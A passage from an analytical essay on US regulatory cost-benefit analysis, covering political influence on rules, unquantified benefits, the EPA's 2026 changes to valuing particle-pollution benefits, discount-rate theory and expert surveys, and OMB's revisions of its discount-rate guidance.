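Politics seemed to matter more. Shapiro and Morrall treated a rule as politically prominent if it drew more public comments than the median rule or came out in the last six months of an administration. Their summary, *Appreciating the Politics Inside Benefit-Cost Analysis* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), reports that 17 of 25 less prominent rules had net benefits above the median, while 30 of 44 prominent ones fell below it. Analyses that showed a small net benefit, between zero and $100 million, also contained less information. Shapiro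 and Morrall suspect that some agencies do less careful analysis to get a rule's net benefit just above zero.

However, the net benefits in this study were the agencies' own forecasts. A more careful analyst might find extra costs or correct an inflated benefit, which would lower the reported net benefits even if the analysis had improved the rule. The study is therefore better evidence that politics affects rules or their reported benefits than that analysis has no effect.

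Ellig and McLaughlin (2010) looked for influence more directly in *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008*. Their team read every economically significant rule that agencies proposed that year, together with its analysis. In about 20% of cases, the documents indicated that the analysis had affected a significant decision, and in more than 40% there was no sign that the agency had used it. Better analyses were more likely to show signs of use. But an agency can cite an analysis to defend a choice it has already made, and an economist can change a rule in a meeting that leaves no written record, so the true share could be lower or higher than 20%.

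### Which way White House review pushes

An analysis could also affect rules in only one direction. Driesen (2006), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis Neutral?*, tested Sunstein's claim that analysis strengthens some protections and weakens others. The General Accounting Office, which investigates the government for Congress, had found that White House review significantly affected 25 of 85 draft rules reviewed in 2001 and 2002. Driesen found that the reviewers sought changes that would weaken health, safety or environmental protection in 24 of the 25, and that the change they sought in the other had no clear effect on safety.

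This is strong evidence about White House review but weaker evidence about cost-benefit analysis, because agencies had supplied such an analysis for only six of the 25 rules. In all six cases, the agency had found that benefits exceeded costs, but the reviewers still pushed for a weaker rule. In three of those cases, the reviewers do not seem to have disputed the agency's conclusion.

One of the six limited pollution from snowmobiles. The EPA first proposed a 50% cut and estimated that the fuel savings alone would be worth more than twice the cost. OIRA wanted the environmental benefits quantified and asked whether some models might disappear from the market. The EPA settled for a 30% cut in carbon monoxide.

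A reviewer can have a good economic reason to weaken a rule that passes a cost-benefit test. Suppose a strict limit costs $1.2 billion and brings $2 billion in benefits, while a looser one costs $300 million and brings $1.6 billion. The looser limit has a net benefit of $1.3 billion, compared with $800 million for the strict one. That could explain some of the 24 cases. But if reviewers were looking for the largest net benefit, they should occasionally have found a rule that was too weak.

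Review can also affect rules that never reach the White House. Officials at the Department of Transportation told the General Accounting Office that they did not propose some provisions because they knew OIRA would object. Hahn and Tetlock count this deterrence as a likely benefit of analysis. But if Driesen is right about the direction of review, the deterrence also keeps agencies from proposing worthwhile protections, and nobody would see that those proposals were missing.

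### Benefits without a number

Analysts can rarely put a dollar value on all of a rule's effects. *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation under Uncertainty* (Masur and Posner, 2016) covers all 106 major rules that US agencies issued from 2010 to 2013 and lists which effects were quantified.

| What the agency quantified | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| All costs and benefits | 2 |
| Some costs and some benefits | 48 |
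| Costs but no benefits | 36 |
| Benefits but no costs | 9 |
| Neither | 11 |

Agencies gave no figure for benefits in 47 rules and no figure for costs in 20. The Department of Agriculture, for instance, estimated that healthier school lunches would cost $3.2 billion, but said it could not estimate how much they would reduce obesity. As recently as the 2023 fiscal year, 36.7% of 30 major rules reviewed did not quantify either costs or benefits, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis*.

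The EPA has a reputation for doing cost-benefit analysis better than other agencies, but its analyses also have large gaps. Sinden (2019), in *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits*, studied 45 of them from 2002 to 2015. In 80% of them, the agency left out a type of benefit it had described as at least potentially important, because it lacked the data to quantify that benefit.

Economists disagree about how to count benefits that an agency has not quantified. In a study of 136 rules, Robert Hahn counted them as zero, partly to give agencies a reason to produce figures. He therefore treated a rule requiring double hulls on oil tankers as if it had no benefit. Masur and Posner think an agency should publish its best guess, explain it, and revise it once the rule has produced some evidence. This seems better than using zero, since an agency that issues a rule must believe its benefit is worth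 something.

They also suspect that some gaps are deliberate. An agency may find it less embarrassing to call a benefit unquantifiable than to publish a figure smaller than the cost. The label can also help an agency justify repealing a rule. In 2017, Sinden notes, the EPA cut its estimate of the benefits of an Obama-era wetlands rule by 85–90% by labeling benefits unquantifiable after it had already quantified them. The rule then failed a cost-benefit test, which helped the agency argue for repealing it.

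### Fine particles as a side benefit

The largest benefit that agencies have put a dollar value on comes from reducing fine particles, or PM2.5. These particles are less than 2.5 micrometres across, and long-term exposure to them causes early deaths. Resources for the Future reports that preventing deaths from fine particles and ozone accounts for most of the benefits counted for federal regulations in recent decades. A change in how the EPA treats these two pollutants can therefore change whether the benefits of much US regulation appear to exceed its costs.

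Many of these benefits come from rules aimed at something else. In 2011 the EPA limited mercury from power plants, at a cost of $9.6 billion a year. It valued the benefits of less mercury at about $5 million a year, because it had put a dollar value on just one effect, the IQ that children lose when their mothers eat contaminated fish during pregnancy. But the controls would also reduce fine particles, and the agency estimated total benefits of $37 billion to $90 billion a year, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015). The Court ruled against the EPA for ignoring costs when it decided to regulate, and left open whether the agency could count the side benefits.

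Critics say that counting incidental cuts in particle pollution as benefits lets an agency justify almost any air rule, even if the pollutant named in the rule hardly matters. They have a point when there is a cheaper way to remove the particles. Suppose a limit on a toxic metal costs $1 billion and brings $50 million in benefits from less metal and $2 billion from fewer particles, for a net benefit of $1.05 billion. If a rule aimed directly at particles would bring the same $2 billion for $600 million, its net benefit would be $1.4 billion, and the agency should prefer it.

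An analyst finds this out by comparing the two rules, which requires counting the particles in both. Leaving them out would make the metal rule look like a loss of $950 million, which would be wrong if the cheaper rule was legally or politically impossible. Omitting them would also be inconsistent, since analysts are supposed to count harmful side effects, such as deaths from a dangerous substitute. The better safeguard is to avoid crediting two rules with removing the same particles.

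### The EPA stops pricing the benefits

On 12 January 2026 the EPA issued its rule on new gas turbines and announced that it would no longer put a money value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It would still estimate emissions, and it still estimated the rule's cost to companies. EPA (2026) notes that the rule was too small to count as economically significant, so the fullest analysis was not required. But the change applied to the two pollutants generally, not just in this rule.

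Fourteen months earlier, when EPA proposed tighter turbine limits alongside its *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024), it put the health benefits at $27 million to $92 million a year. E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* gives the long-term total as up to $670 million. Those figures describe the proposal, so they are only a rough guide to what the final rule might achieve.

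The EPA argued that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision", especially now that the air is cleaner and the remaining effects are less certain. It objected to single best estimates and to counting particle reductions as a side benefit of other rules, and questioned whether reducing particles below the national air quality standard brings any benefit. It said it would resume pricing these effects when it was confident enough in its models.

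Some of this criticism has support outside the administration. *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026), an essay in The Regulatory Review, agrees that the EPA's methods tended to exaggerate the benefits, but rejects leaving the benefits out altogether.

Resources for the Future replies that the agency had published ranges for decades, had consulted experts on how uncertain the death rate was, and had reported results from two major health studies separately because nobody knew which was closer to the truth. Bryan Hubbell, one of the two economists who wrote the reply, helped develop the EPA's methods, so he is defending his own work. But he and Alan Krupnick identify an inconsistency that does not depend on trusting those methods. In the turbine analysis, the agency gives uncertainty in the costs six lines, with no range, and says its cost estimates may be too high. Cost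 forecasts are uncertain too. Simpson found that they ranged from a fifth of the actual cost to 11 times as much. If uncertainty is a reason not to publish a benefit estimate, the same reasoning should apply to costs.

The argument about the air quality standard is also weak. The EPA lowered the annual standard for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre in 2024. If air that meets the standard is harmless, then cutting particles from 11 to 10 micrograms would have saved lives in 2025 but not in 2023, even though the particles' effect on health had not changed. In the 2024 rule, the EPA said that studies continued to support a link between particles and deaths with no safe threshold, though it acknowledged more doubt about levels below about 8 micrograms.

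That doubt is a good reason to report several estimates. Resources for the Future's *Pending Deregulation of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Could Create Significant Negative Health Effects* suggests varying the assumptions about how toxic the particles are, whether there is a threshold, and how much people value a lower risk of death. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that the hypothetical pollution limit prevents 200 deaths or none. The expected number is then 100, too few to justify the cost of imposing the limit without delay, but an official who saw both estimates could tell which assumption made the difference.

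For other rules the uncertainty hardly matters. The Salata Institute's *Ignoring Lifesaving When Regulating Air Pollution* cites the EPA's central estimates that the 2024 particle standard would cost about $590 million in 2032 and produce benefits of over $22 billion. The standard would pass even if the benefits were a thirtieth as large. By publishing no figure, the EPA makes it impossible to tell whether a rule passes easily or is a close call.

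Environmental Defense Fund (2026), a campaign group that opposes the change, lists later rules, including standards for toxic emissions from marine tank vessels, that also leave out health benefits. The group and three others have petitioned the EPA to reconsider and strengthen the turbine rule.

### Repealing the endangerment finding

A much larger decision followed in February 2026, when the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. That finding was the legal basis for limiting these gases under the Clean Air Act. At the same time, the agency repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and said this would save Americans more than $1.3 trillion.

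The Regulatory Review's *EPA's Repeal of the Endangerment Finding Will Cost Society* (2026) objects that the EPA put no value on the extra climate damage and did not properly consider the additional smog and soot. The article projects that this pollution will cause over 2,500 early deaths and a million asthma attacks a year.

Economists at Resources for the Future have tried to supply the missing figures. Their series, *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, puts the harm from dirtier air at about $780 billion. That figure cannot simply be subtracted from the $1.3 trillion the EPA claims in savings, because it also covers the proposed repeal of limits on power plants, while the EPA's figure covers only vehicles. The $780 billion also includes only one category of loss.

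Even a large health loss would not necessarily outweigh the claimed savings. Environmental Defense Fund's *Weakening Climate Protections Will Increase Pollution* estimates the health damage from the vehicle repeal at $170 billion to $500 billion by 2055, well below the $1.3 trillion in claimed savings. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the savings estimate is right and on other losses, such as climate damage. In a separate analysis of cars and light trucks, Resources for the Future concludes that the repeal will cost Americans more than $800 billion over about 25 years. If that is correct, the repeal would produce a net loss rather than the net benefit the EPA claims.

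The EPA's legal case rested mainly on the argument that Congress had not given it the authority to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles, not on these calculations. If the courts agree, the standards cannot stand, however large their estimated benefits. But the agency also called the standards futile. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), it divided emissions by source so that each looked small beside a global problem, without fully assessing costs and benefits. The same method can make almost any thinly spread harm look negligible.

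### What the removal shows

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Polarized Times*, Gould (2023) describes rival accounts of the method's history, including one in which it has been a tool for deregulation and another in which it came to support regulation in many areas. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Cost-Benefit Boomerang* offers a way to connect them. It argues that the method's conservative backers expected it to weaken rules because lives and health are harder to price than equipment. Once the EPA could price deaths from fine particles, however, cost-benefit analyses usually supported stricter limits on air pollution.

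One interpretation of the events of 2026 is that officials can manipulate the analysis too easily for it to restrain them, because they can call a benefit unquantifiable, as the EPA did with wetlands, or count only costs. Another is that the figures did restrain officials, who would otherwise have had little reason to remove them.

The second argument is only partly persuasive. Published benefits make a repeal harder to defend. The EPA opened its press release on the 2024 particle standard with the deaths it would prevent and a return of up to $77 for every dollar spent, and opponents of a repeal could quote the same numbers. But officials who would go ahead with a repeal regardless might still remove the figures to avoid bad publicity. Nobody knows whether the EPA would have kept the vehicle standards if it had been required to publish a loss of $800 billion.

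Analysis therefore seems to restrain officials mainly when somebody else can insist on it. The White House can waive its own requirements, and Masur and Posner point out that nobody can enforce the executive orders in court, but judges can still reject a decision as arbitrary under other laws. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled against a fuel economy standard because the highway safety agency had put no value on reducing greenhouse gases, though Masur and Posner say such rulings are rare. Environmental Defense Fund and other groups have sued over the endangerment repeal. If judges applied the 2008 reasoning more widely, an administration could still abandon a protection but would have to publish an estimate of what people would lose.

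## Discounting future harms: theory and surveys of experts

Most of the harm from carbon dioxide emitted today will fall on people decades or centuries from now, so estimates of climate damage depend heavily on the discount rate. A loss of $1 trillion in 100 years has a present value of about $138 billion at 2%, $52 billion at 3% and $1.2 billion at 7%. An analyst using the 7% rate would advise against spending $2 billion today to prevent the loss.

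Economists discount mainly because invested money can earn a return and because people in the future will probably be richer. These two reasons can lead to quite different discount rates.

### The return on other investments

Newell and Pizer (2002), in *Discounting the Benefits of Climate Change Policies Using Uncertain Rates*, give the example of a firm that can borrow at 7%. If an investment of $100 pays more than $7 a year, the firm can repay its lenders and have money left over. By the same reasoning, a government should not spend $100 on a project for future people if it could leave them better off by investing the money elsewhere.

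The right return to use is not obvious. US shares have earned about 7% a year on average, while bonds have earned about 4% before tax and 2% after. Part of the return on shares is a reward for taking risks, so economists who want a rate for safe benefits usually look at government bonds. The choice matters greatly over long periods, since a benefit 400 years away is worth 200 million times as much discounted at 2% as at 7%.

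The argument also assumes that somebody would invest the money and pass on the proceeds. If a government cancels a sea wall and taxpayers spend the savings on holidays, the people living on that coast in 2126 get nothing in return.

### Richer descendants and the Ramsey rule

The argument from wealth goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published a theory of saving in 1928. Like income weighting, the argument assumes that an extra dollar matters less to richer people, and it uses the same exponent η. Economists often assume that an extra dollar's value to someone who consumes c dollars a year is proportional to c^−η. If η is 1, a person who consumes twice as much gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar, and if η is 2, a quarter as much.

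Some economists also count wellbeing itself for less the later it comes, even if the later person is no richer. The yearly rate at which they do so is called pure time preference, or δ. Suppose people give up x dollars today so that someone can have $1 in t years. The sacrifice is just worth making when

x × c₀^−η = e^(−δt) × cₜ^−η

where c₀ is consumption per person today and cₜ is consumption per person in t years. The left side is the wellbeing lost now, and the right side is the wellbeing gained later, reduced for time alone. If consumption grows at a yearly rate g, then cₜ = c₀ × e^(gt), and the equation becomes

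x = e^(−(δ + ηg)t)

The dollar is therefore worth less today the further away it is, and its value falls at the yearly rate

r = δ + ηg

This is the Ramsey rule, in which the discount rate is pure time preference plus the rate at which extra money loses value as people get richer. In an ideal economy without taxes or risk, people would save until the return on investment equalled this rate, so the arguments from investment and wealth would give the same number. They can give different numbers in real economies, which have both taxes and risk.

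The rule can also give a negative rate. If δ is 0.5%, η is 1 and consumption shrinks by 1% a year, r is −0.5%. A dollar in the future is then worth more than a dollar today, because the people who receive it will be poorer.

### Stern against Nordhaus

In 2006 the British economist Nicholas Stern published a review for his government that called for rapid cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. The American economist William Nordhaus, who had built one of the best-known models of the climate and the economy, favoured cuts that started gently and grew. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2006) argued that Stern's conclusions depended decisively on a near-zero discount rate. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives Stern's long-term rate as 1.4% and Nordhaus's as 4.5%. The inputs below produce those rates.

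| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Loss of value with wealth (η) | 1 | 2 |
| Growth in consumption (g) | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Discount rate (δ + ηg) | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Value today of a $1 trillion loss in 100 years | $249 billion | $12 billion |

Critics mostly attacked Stern's low rate of pure time preference, but that accounts for only 1.4 points of the 3.1-point gap between his discount rate and Nordhaus's. The other 1.7 points come from the wealth term, mainly because Nordhaus used a higher η.

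Stern chose his inputs on ethical grounds. He thought people should not count for less because they are born later, so his 0.1% annual rate allows only for the chance that humanity will die out, which comes to almost 10% over a century. Nordhaus chose inputs to match market returns. But those returns show how people trade off their own spending over time, and it's doubtful that they also show how much the living owe to people not yet born.

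Nordhaus replied with the example of a "wrinkle" in the climate that would reduce world output by 0.01% every year from 2200 onwards. In the version quoted in the Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs Stern*, he calculated that Stern's method would justify paying 15% of a year's world consumption today to remove it. Stern's inputs in the table give about 8% of a year's output, still a startling amount for a loss that hardly anyone would notice. With Nordhaus's inputs, removing the wrinkle is worth less than a thousandth of 1% of a year's output.

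Stern's inputs give such a large figure because the damage grows with the economy at 1.3% a year, which nearly offsets the discount rate. About half of the total comes from losses after 2890. Someone who didn't discount for time at all could therefore still refuse to pay, if they doubted that the wrinkle would last that long or that people much richer than us would leave it in place. Nordhaus also warned that near-zero discount rates could be dangerous outside climate policy, for instance if they led a government to start a war now to prevent a remote threat.

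### Why an uncertain rate falls over time

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, explains why an analyst who is unsure of the right discount rate over a long period should average the present values under each possible rate, not the rates themselves. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, using 4% would therefore be a mistake. The table averages the present values of a $100 benefit at those two rates.

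| Years until the benefit | Value at 1% | Value at 7% | Average value | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $90.53 | $50.83 | $70.68 | 3.5% |
| 100 | $36.97 | $0.12 | $18.54 | 1.7% |
| 400 | $1.87 | almost nothing | $0.93 | 1.2% |

The effective rate is the single rate that gives the same value as the average. After a century, the 7% case contributes almost nothing to the average, so the result depends almost entirely on the 1% case. With this method, a $1 trillion loss in 100 years is worth about $185 billion today, compared with $20 billion at a flat 4%.

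Averaging future values seems to give the opposite answer. If someone invests $1 for 100 years, it grows to $2.70 at 1% and $868 at 7%. The average is $435, which implies a rate of about 6.3%. Economists resolve the conflict by weighting each case by how much a dollar would matter in it. If returns are low because the economy has grown slowly, people will be poorer and will value the money more, so the low-return case should get more weight than its probability alone would give it.

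The rate also has to stay high or low for a long time. Cropper, Freeman and colleagues point out in *Declining Discount Rates* that if each year's rate were independent of the last, the effective rate would not decline, because good and bad years would largely cancel out.

Newell and Pizer (2003), in *Discounting the distant future*, used two centuries of US interest rates to see how long such deviations last. They compared two models that both start at 4%. In one, rates drift back towards an average. In the other, a random walk, the best guess for next year's rate is always this year's rate. Their 2002 article gives these values, and the last column shows the benefit of emitting one ton less carbon in 2000.

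| Assumption about interest rates | $100 in 100 years | $100 in 200 years | One ton less carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4% | $1.98 | $0.04 | $5.74 |
| Drift back to an average | $2.61 | $0.10 | $6.52 |
| Random walk | $5.09 | $1.54 | $10.44 |

Newell and Pizer could not tell from the data which model was right. They estimated that 98% of a deviation remains after a year, so half would be gone in about 34 years. In a random walk, 100% would remain. Two centuries of data are too few to distinguish 98% from 100%, yet the choice of model changes the present value of $100 received in 200 years by a factor of 15. Cordes had the same worry about the declining rates in the 2023 draft of Circular A-4. He thought their exact path would depend heavily on the assumptions behind it.

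Uncertainty about growth can also lower the discount rate. In an example from Cropper and colleagues, consumption grows by either 1% or 3% a year on average, with equal probability. With δ at zero and η at 2, the effective rate falls from 3.8% today to 2% after 300 years.

A declining discount rate can also make a government contradict itself. Suppose that, at any date, it discounts the next 100 years at 5% a year and later years at 0%. In 2000 it would accept a loss of $1 in 2150 for a gain of $2 in 2200, because both dates are more than 100 years away and the gain isn't discounted relative to the loss. By 2100 both dates are within 100 years, so the $2 is worth only 17 cents in 2150 money, and the government would want to cancel the plan. Newell and Pizer's version avoids this problem because their government changes its plans only when it learns something new about interest rates.

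### Discounting for time alone

The philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen rejected pure time preference. At a discount rate of 5% a year, preventing one death next year counts for as much as preventing about 285 million deaths 400 years from now. They accepted that distant predictions are less reliable, and that people may find a remedy for some harms before they occur. But an analyst can account for both by lowering the probability of the harm, and if the prediction is correct, the harm's date is no further reason to care less about it.

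This seems right, and it also makes the analysis clearer, because a single discount rate hides the separate probabilities behind it. The chance that a future medicine will cure radiation sickness is unrelated to the chance that a dam will fail, and neither is likely to change by the same percentage every year.

The main reply is that equal concern for everyone who will ever live would demand too much of people alive now. In a simple economy where investment earns 4% and growth comes only from saving, the Ramsey rule implies that people should save the following share of their income:

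(r − δ) / (η × r)

With Stern's δ of 0.1% and η of 1, the share of output to be saved is 97.5%, which is absurd. Raising δ to 1.5% lowers it to 62.5%, but raising η to 2 instead lowers it to about 49%. More realistic models require less saving, because technology also makes people richer. Even in the simple model, the excessive saving is a better reason to raise η than to discount future wellbeing.

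Mogensen offers a different defence in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggesting that most moral philosophers, who think δ should be zero, may have overlooked reasons for partiality between generations. Parents are permitted to do more for their own children than for strangers, and perhaps a generation may likewise favour its children over remote descendants.

Partiality of this kind would not obviously support a constant discount rate. It might explain why people care more about their grandchildren than about people in 2400, but it hardly explains why they should care more about people in 2400 than about people in 2500. It is also a better excuse for not helping than for doing harm. Parents may buy their child a bicycle instead of giving the money to a stranger, but they may not poison the stranger's well to save money for their child.

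### Lives, money and endless delay

The philosopher John Broome thinks much of the dispute comes from confusing goods with wellbeing. Economists mostly discount goods. A later dollar or loaf of bread can be worth less because people will have more of them, but it doesn't follow that a later person's wellbeing is worth less.

Lives are an awkward case for discounting because analysts price them like goods. Heinzerling objects that lives, unlike money, can't be invested to yield more lives later. The legal scholar Richard Revesz, who later ran OIRA, accepts some discounting when a person exposed to a danger now would fall ill later, because people weigh their own present against their own future. He rejects it for people not yet born, because no single person is making that trade-off.

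Defenders answer that they are discounting the money people would pay for safety, not the lives. But then the price should rise as people get richer. If the VSL grows in proportion to income, as the OECD's comparison of countries suggests, its growth offsets part of the discount. The net rate for preventing deaths is

r − g = δ + (η − 1) × g

If η is 1, only pure time preference is left. Suppose that δ is 0.5%, η is 1 and g is 1.6%, and that the pollution limit would prevent 200 deaths a century from now. Preventing those deaths is worth about $250 million today if the VSL stays at $10 million, but about $1.2 billion, roughly the cost of the limit, if the VSL rises with income. An analyst who discounts at the full rate but keeps today's VSL therefore assumes that people will become richer but will pay no more for their safety.

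Not discounting lives at all creates a more extreme version of the difficulty that Morrall raised, which Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin described in 1983. Suppose a government can spend $1.2 billion to prevent 200 deaths this year, or invest the money at 3% and prevent 206 deaths next year. If later deaths count equally, it should wait. Next year it faces the same choice and should wait again, so it never prevents any deaths.

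The paradox depends on assumptions that seldom hold for regulation. When the government delays a pollution limit, no money is invested for future victims, just as none was when the sea wall was cancelled. The cost of preventing a death may also rise with wages, which reduces the gain from waiting. Even if the money were invested, waiting a year to save six more people would not be absurd unless the government kept waiting forever, which it can avoid by setting a date to act.

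### What the experts recommend

Drupp and colleagues wanted to know how common the views of Stern and Nordhaus were. They identified 627 economists who had published on discounting, and 197 responded in 2014, 185 of them with numerical answers. They asked about a global public project with effects lasting more than 100 years.

The median recommended rate was 2%, and answers ranged from 0% to 10%. Participants also gave the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending. A rate of 2% was acceptable to 77% of them, compared with 58% for Stern's 1.4% and 31% for Nordhaus's 4.5%. Some rate between 1% and 3% was acceptable to 92%.

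The economists agreed less about the inputs. The most common answer for pure time preference was zero, but the median was 0.5% and the highest was 8%. When Drupp and colleagues put each economist's inputs into the Ramsey rule, the median result was 3%, one percentage point higher than the median recommendation. Only 36 economists recommended exactly the rate the rule gave. Many economists explained that they had also allowed for uncertainty, or for nature becoming scarcer and more valuable as other goods become plentiful.

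The 2% rate is for benefits that people can count on. The rate should be higher for a project whose benefits come mainly when the economy is doing well, and lower for one whose benefits, like those of insurance, come in bad times. Protection against a disaster may well call for the lower rate.

Economists have no special authority on what the living owe to later generations, so the same team also surveyed philosophers. In *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) identified 46 philosophers with relevant publications, 29 of whom took part. Only 11 gave a discount rate. Their mean was 2.27%, the same as the economists', and all but one accepted 2%.

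Eighteen philosophers gave no rate, partly because of objections to the method, which is a reason for caution. Some preferred rules that would protect resources or the rights of future people. One would set η at 0 for wrongful harm to future generations, such as climate change, and at 1.5 for everything else. On that view, later people's wealth makes it less important to benefit them but doesn't excuse harming them.

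Nesje and colleagues also ran an updated version of Nordhaus's climate model with both groups' inputs. When they used the median of each input, the model valued the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide in 2020 at $219 for the philosophers and $227 for the economists, and limited warming to about 1.4°C by 2100. When they instead ran the model separately for each expert and took the median result, the values were $112 and $130, with warming of 1.8°C. The two professions' results were similar either way, but the price of carbon depended heavily on how the researchers combined the experts' answers.

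### What a shared number leaves open

Agreement on 2% helps an official who has to choose a rate, and it makes 7% hard to defend for safe benefits to later generations. But most economists could accept rates from 1% to 3%, and over that range the present value of a $1 trillion loss in 100 years falls from $370 billion to $52 billion.

The two professions also reached similar discount rates from different inputs. The philosophers had a lower δ but a higher η, and these differences cancel out at ordinary rates of growth. Without growth, the wealth term is zero, so only the difference in δ remains.

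| | Median economist | Median philosopher |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.075% |
| Loss of value with wealth (η) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Ramsey rate if consumption grows by 1.6% a year | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Ramsey rate if consumption does not grow | 0.5% | 0.075% |
| Value today of a $1 trillion loss in 100 years, without growth | $607 billion | $928 billion |

A catastrophe could stop or reverse economic growth, so analysts cannot simply apply the 2% discount rate to the losses it would cause. They would have to estimate how poor the survivors would be and then decide whether a later person's suffering counts for less, the question on which the experts disagreed most.

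## How governments have set and revised discount rates

The US government's main discount rate for regulation was originally 10%, and fell to 7% in 1992 and to 2% in 2023. In 2025 the Trump administration restored the 2003 rules, under which agencies report results at both 3% and 7%. Britain lowered its main rate from 3.5% to 3% in 2026.

### From 10% to 2% and back

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has set American discount rates in two circulars, A-94 for public spending and A-4 for regulation. Its original rate of 10%, which Morrall used in 1986 to discount future deaths, was an estimate of what private investment earned after inflation. In October 1992, OMB cut the rate to 7%, which was closer to what investment had recently earned.

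The 2003 Circular A-4 kept the 7% discount rate and added a second rate of 3%. It defined the 7% rate as the average "before-tax rate of return to private capital", as quoted in American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*. The 3% rate is the social rate of time preference, at which people trade spending now against spending later. Cordes describes the 7% as an after-tax return and calculates that it would imply a market interest rate of 14%, which seems far too high for this century. Under the Circular's before-tax definition, adding 3% inflation gives a market interest rate of only 10%, so the 7% rate was less extreme than Cordes suggests.

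OMB proposed a single default rate of 1.7% in April 2023 and settled on 2% that November. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025), the revised circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 but to most final rules only from 1 January 2025. President Trump ordered its withdrawal at the end of January, and OMB restored the 2003 version in February. In April, OMB's director also restored the October 1992 version of Circular A-94, which covers public spending, in a single paragraph that gave no reasons (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

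The 2003 Circular A-4 was still the guiding document when Cordes wrote in February 2026. One of the government's two discount rates for regulation dates from 1992. In March 2026, OMB (2026) issued its yearly update of certain rates under Circular A-94, but these apply to leasing and cost-effectiveness decisions, not to regulation.

EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* cites experts who invoke the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act against the reversal. The Act requires outside peer review of OMB's guidelines on costs and benefits. The 2003 text went through peer review when it was new, which weakens the objection.

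The administration uses only a 7% rate for its order that agencies repeal ten rules for each new one. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* converts every cost and saving into an equal yearly amount that lasts forever, so a one-time saving of $200 million counts as $14 million a year. At 2%, it would count as only $4 million a year. The higher rate therefore lets temporary savings offset much more of a permanent cost. OIRA argues that the choice of rate does not favour costs or savings, but that is true only when both last equally long.

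### How officials arrived at 2%

OMB averaged the yield on 10-year government bonds over 1993–2022 and subtracted inflation, which gave 1.7%. Critics of the draft pointed out that the usual consumer price index overstates inflation because it does not fully reflect how people switch to cheaper goods when prices change. An index that better accounts for this switching shows inflation about 0.3 percentage points lower, which raises the return above inflation to 2%.

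OMB had used almost the same method in 2003 and got about 3%. According to a summary from the American Economic Association, the changes in data and price index raised the 2023 estimate, so the fall in the rate came from lower bond returns, not from those changes. One common measure of the rate had been below 3% in every quarter since 2003.

Cordes, one of eight peer reviewers of the draft, thought 1.7% was falsely precise and probably too low. The Federal Reserve had kept bond yields down for part of the period, partly by buying bonds. Cordes preferred a default of 3%, with a low alternative of 2% and a high alternative of 4% or 5%.

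The Federal Reserve's bond purchases began in late 2008, so they cannot explain the low returns of the preceding five years. British evidence also supports a figure near 2%. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) agree that bond purchases once distorted British yields but think this matters much less now. In June 2026 inflation-protected British government bonds still paid only 1.7–2.2% above inflation.

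### When a rule displaces investment

A harder problem for the 2% rate is that some of a rule's cost comes out of investment, which earns more than government bonds. To account for this, the 2003 Circular had agencies repeat the whole calculation at 7%. The 2023 version favoured a method called the shadow price of capital, which converts lost investment into the spending people will eventually give up.

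Suppose an investment pays 7% a year forever and its owners spend the proceeds. At a 2% discount rate, each dollar invested is worth 0.07 / 0.02 = $3.50. If a quarter of the pollution limit's $1.2 billion cost came out of such investments, the cost would count as

0.9 + (0.3 × 3.5) = $1.95 billion.

The delayed limit has benefits of $1.35 billion at 2%, so it would now fail. The $3.50 figure is extreme because few investments last forever, but the example shows that a low discount rate does not guarantee approval.

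The two methods differ most over long periods. Even if the whole cost came out of investment, the shadow price would multiply that cost by at most 3.5 in this example. Raising the discount rate from 2% to 7%, by contrast, divides the value of a benefit 100 years away by about 120. The shadow price therefore accounts for lost investment without reducing distant benefits to almost nothing. Cordes accepts that this approach is correct in principle, but doubts that agencies could apply it consistently without more detailed examples.

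### Catastrophes and future generations

Under the 2003 Circular, an agency whose rule has important effects on later generations may add a calculation with a "lower but positive discount rate", but it must still report results at 3% and 7%. The 2023 version made 2% the default rate for the main result, allowed rates that decline over time, and directed agencies to extend the analysis far enough into the future to capture all of a rule's costs and benefits.

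The change to the treatment of risk may have mattered more for catastrophes. The 2003 Circular assumes risk neutrality by default, which means agencies value an uncertain outcome at its average. The 2023 version dropped that assumption and let agencies give more weight to losses that leave people poor, using the same exponent of 1.4 as for income weights.

Take someone who spends $50,000 a year and faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a large part of it. The most they would pay to remove the risk is the sum x for which

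(50,000 − x)^−0.4 = 0.999 × 50,000^−0.4 + 0.001 × L^−0.4

where L is what they would have left to spend after the loss.

| Possible loss | Value if risk-neutral (2003 default) | Value with an exponent of 1.4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of spending | $5.00 | $5.40 |
| 50% of spending | $25 | $40 |
| 90% of spending | $45 | $188 |

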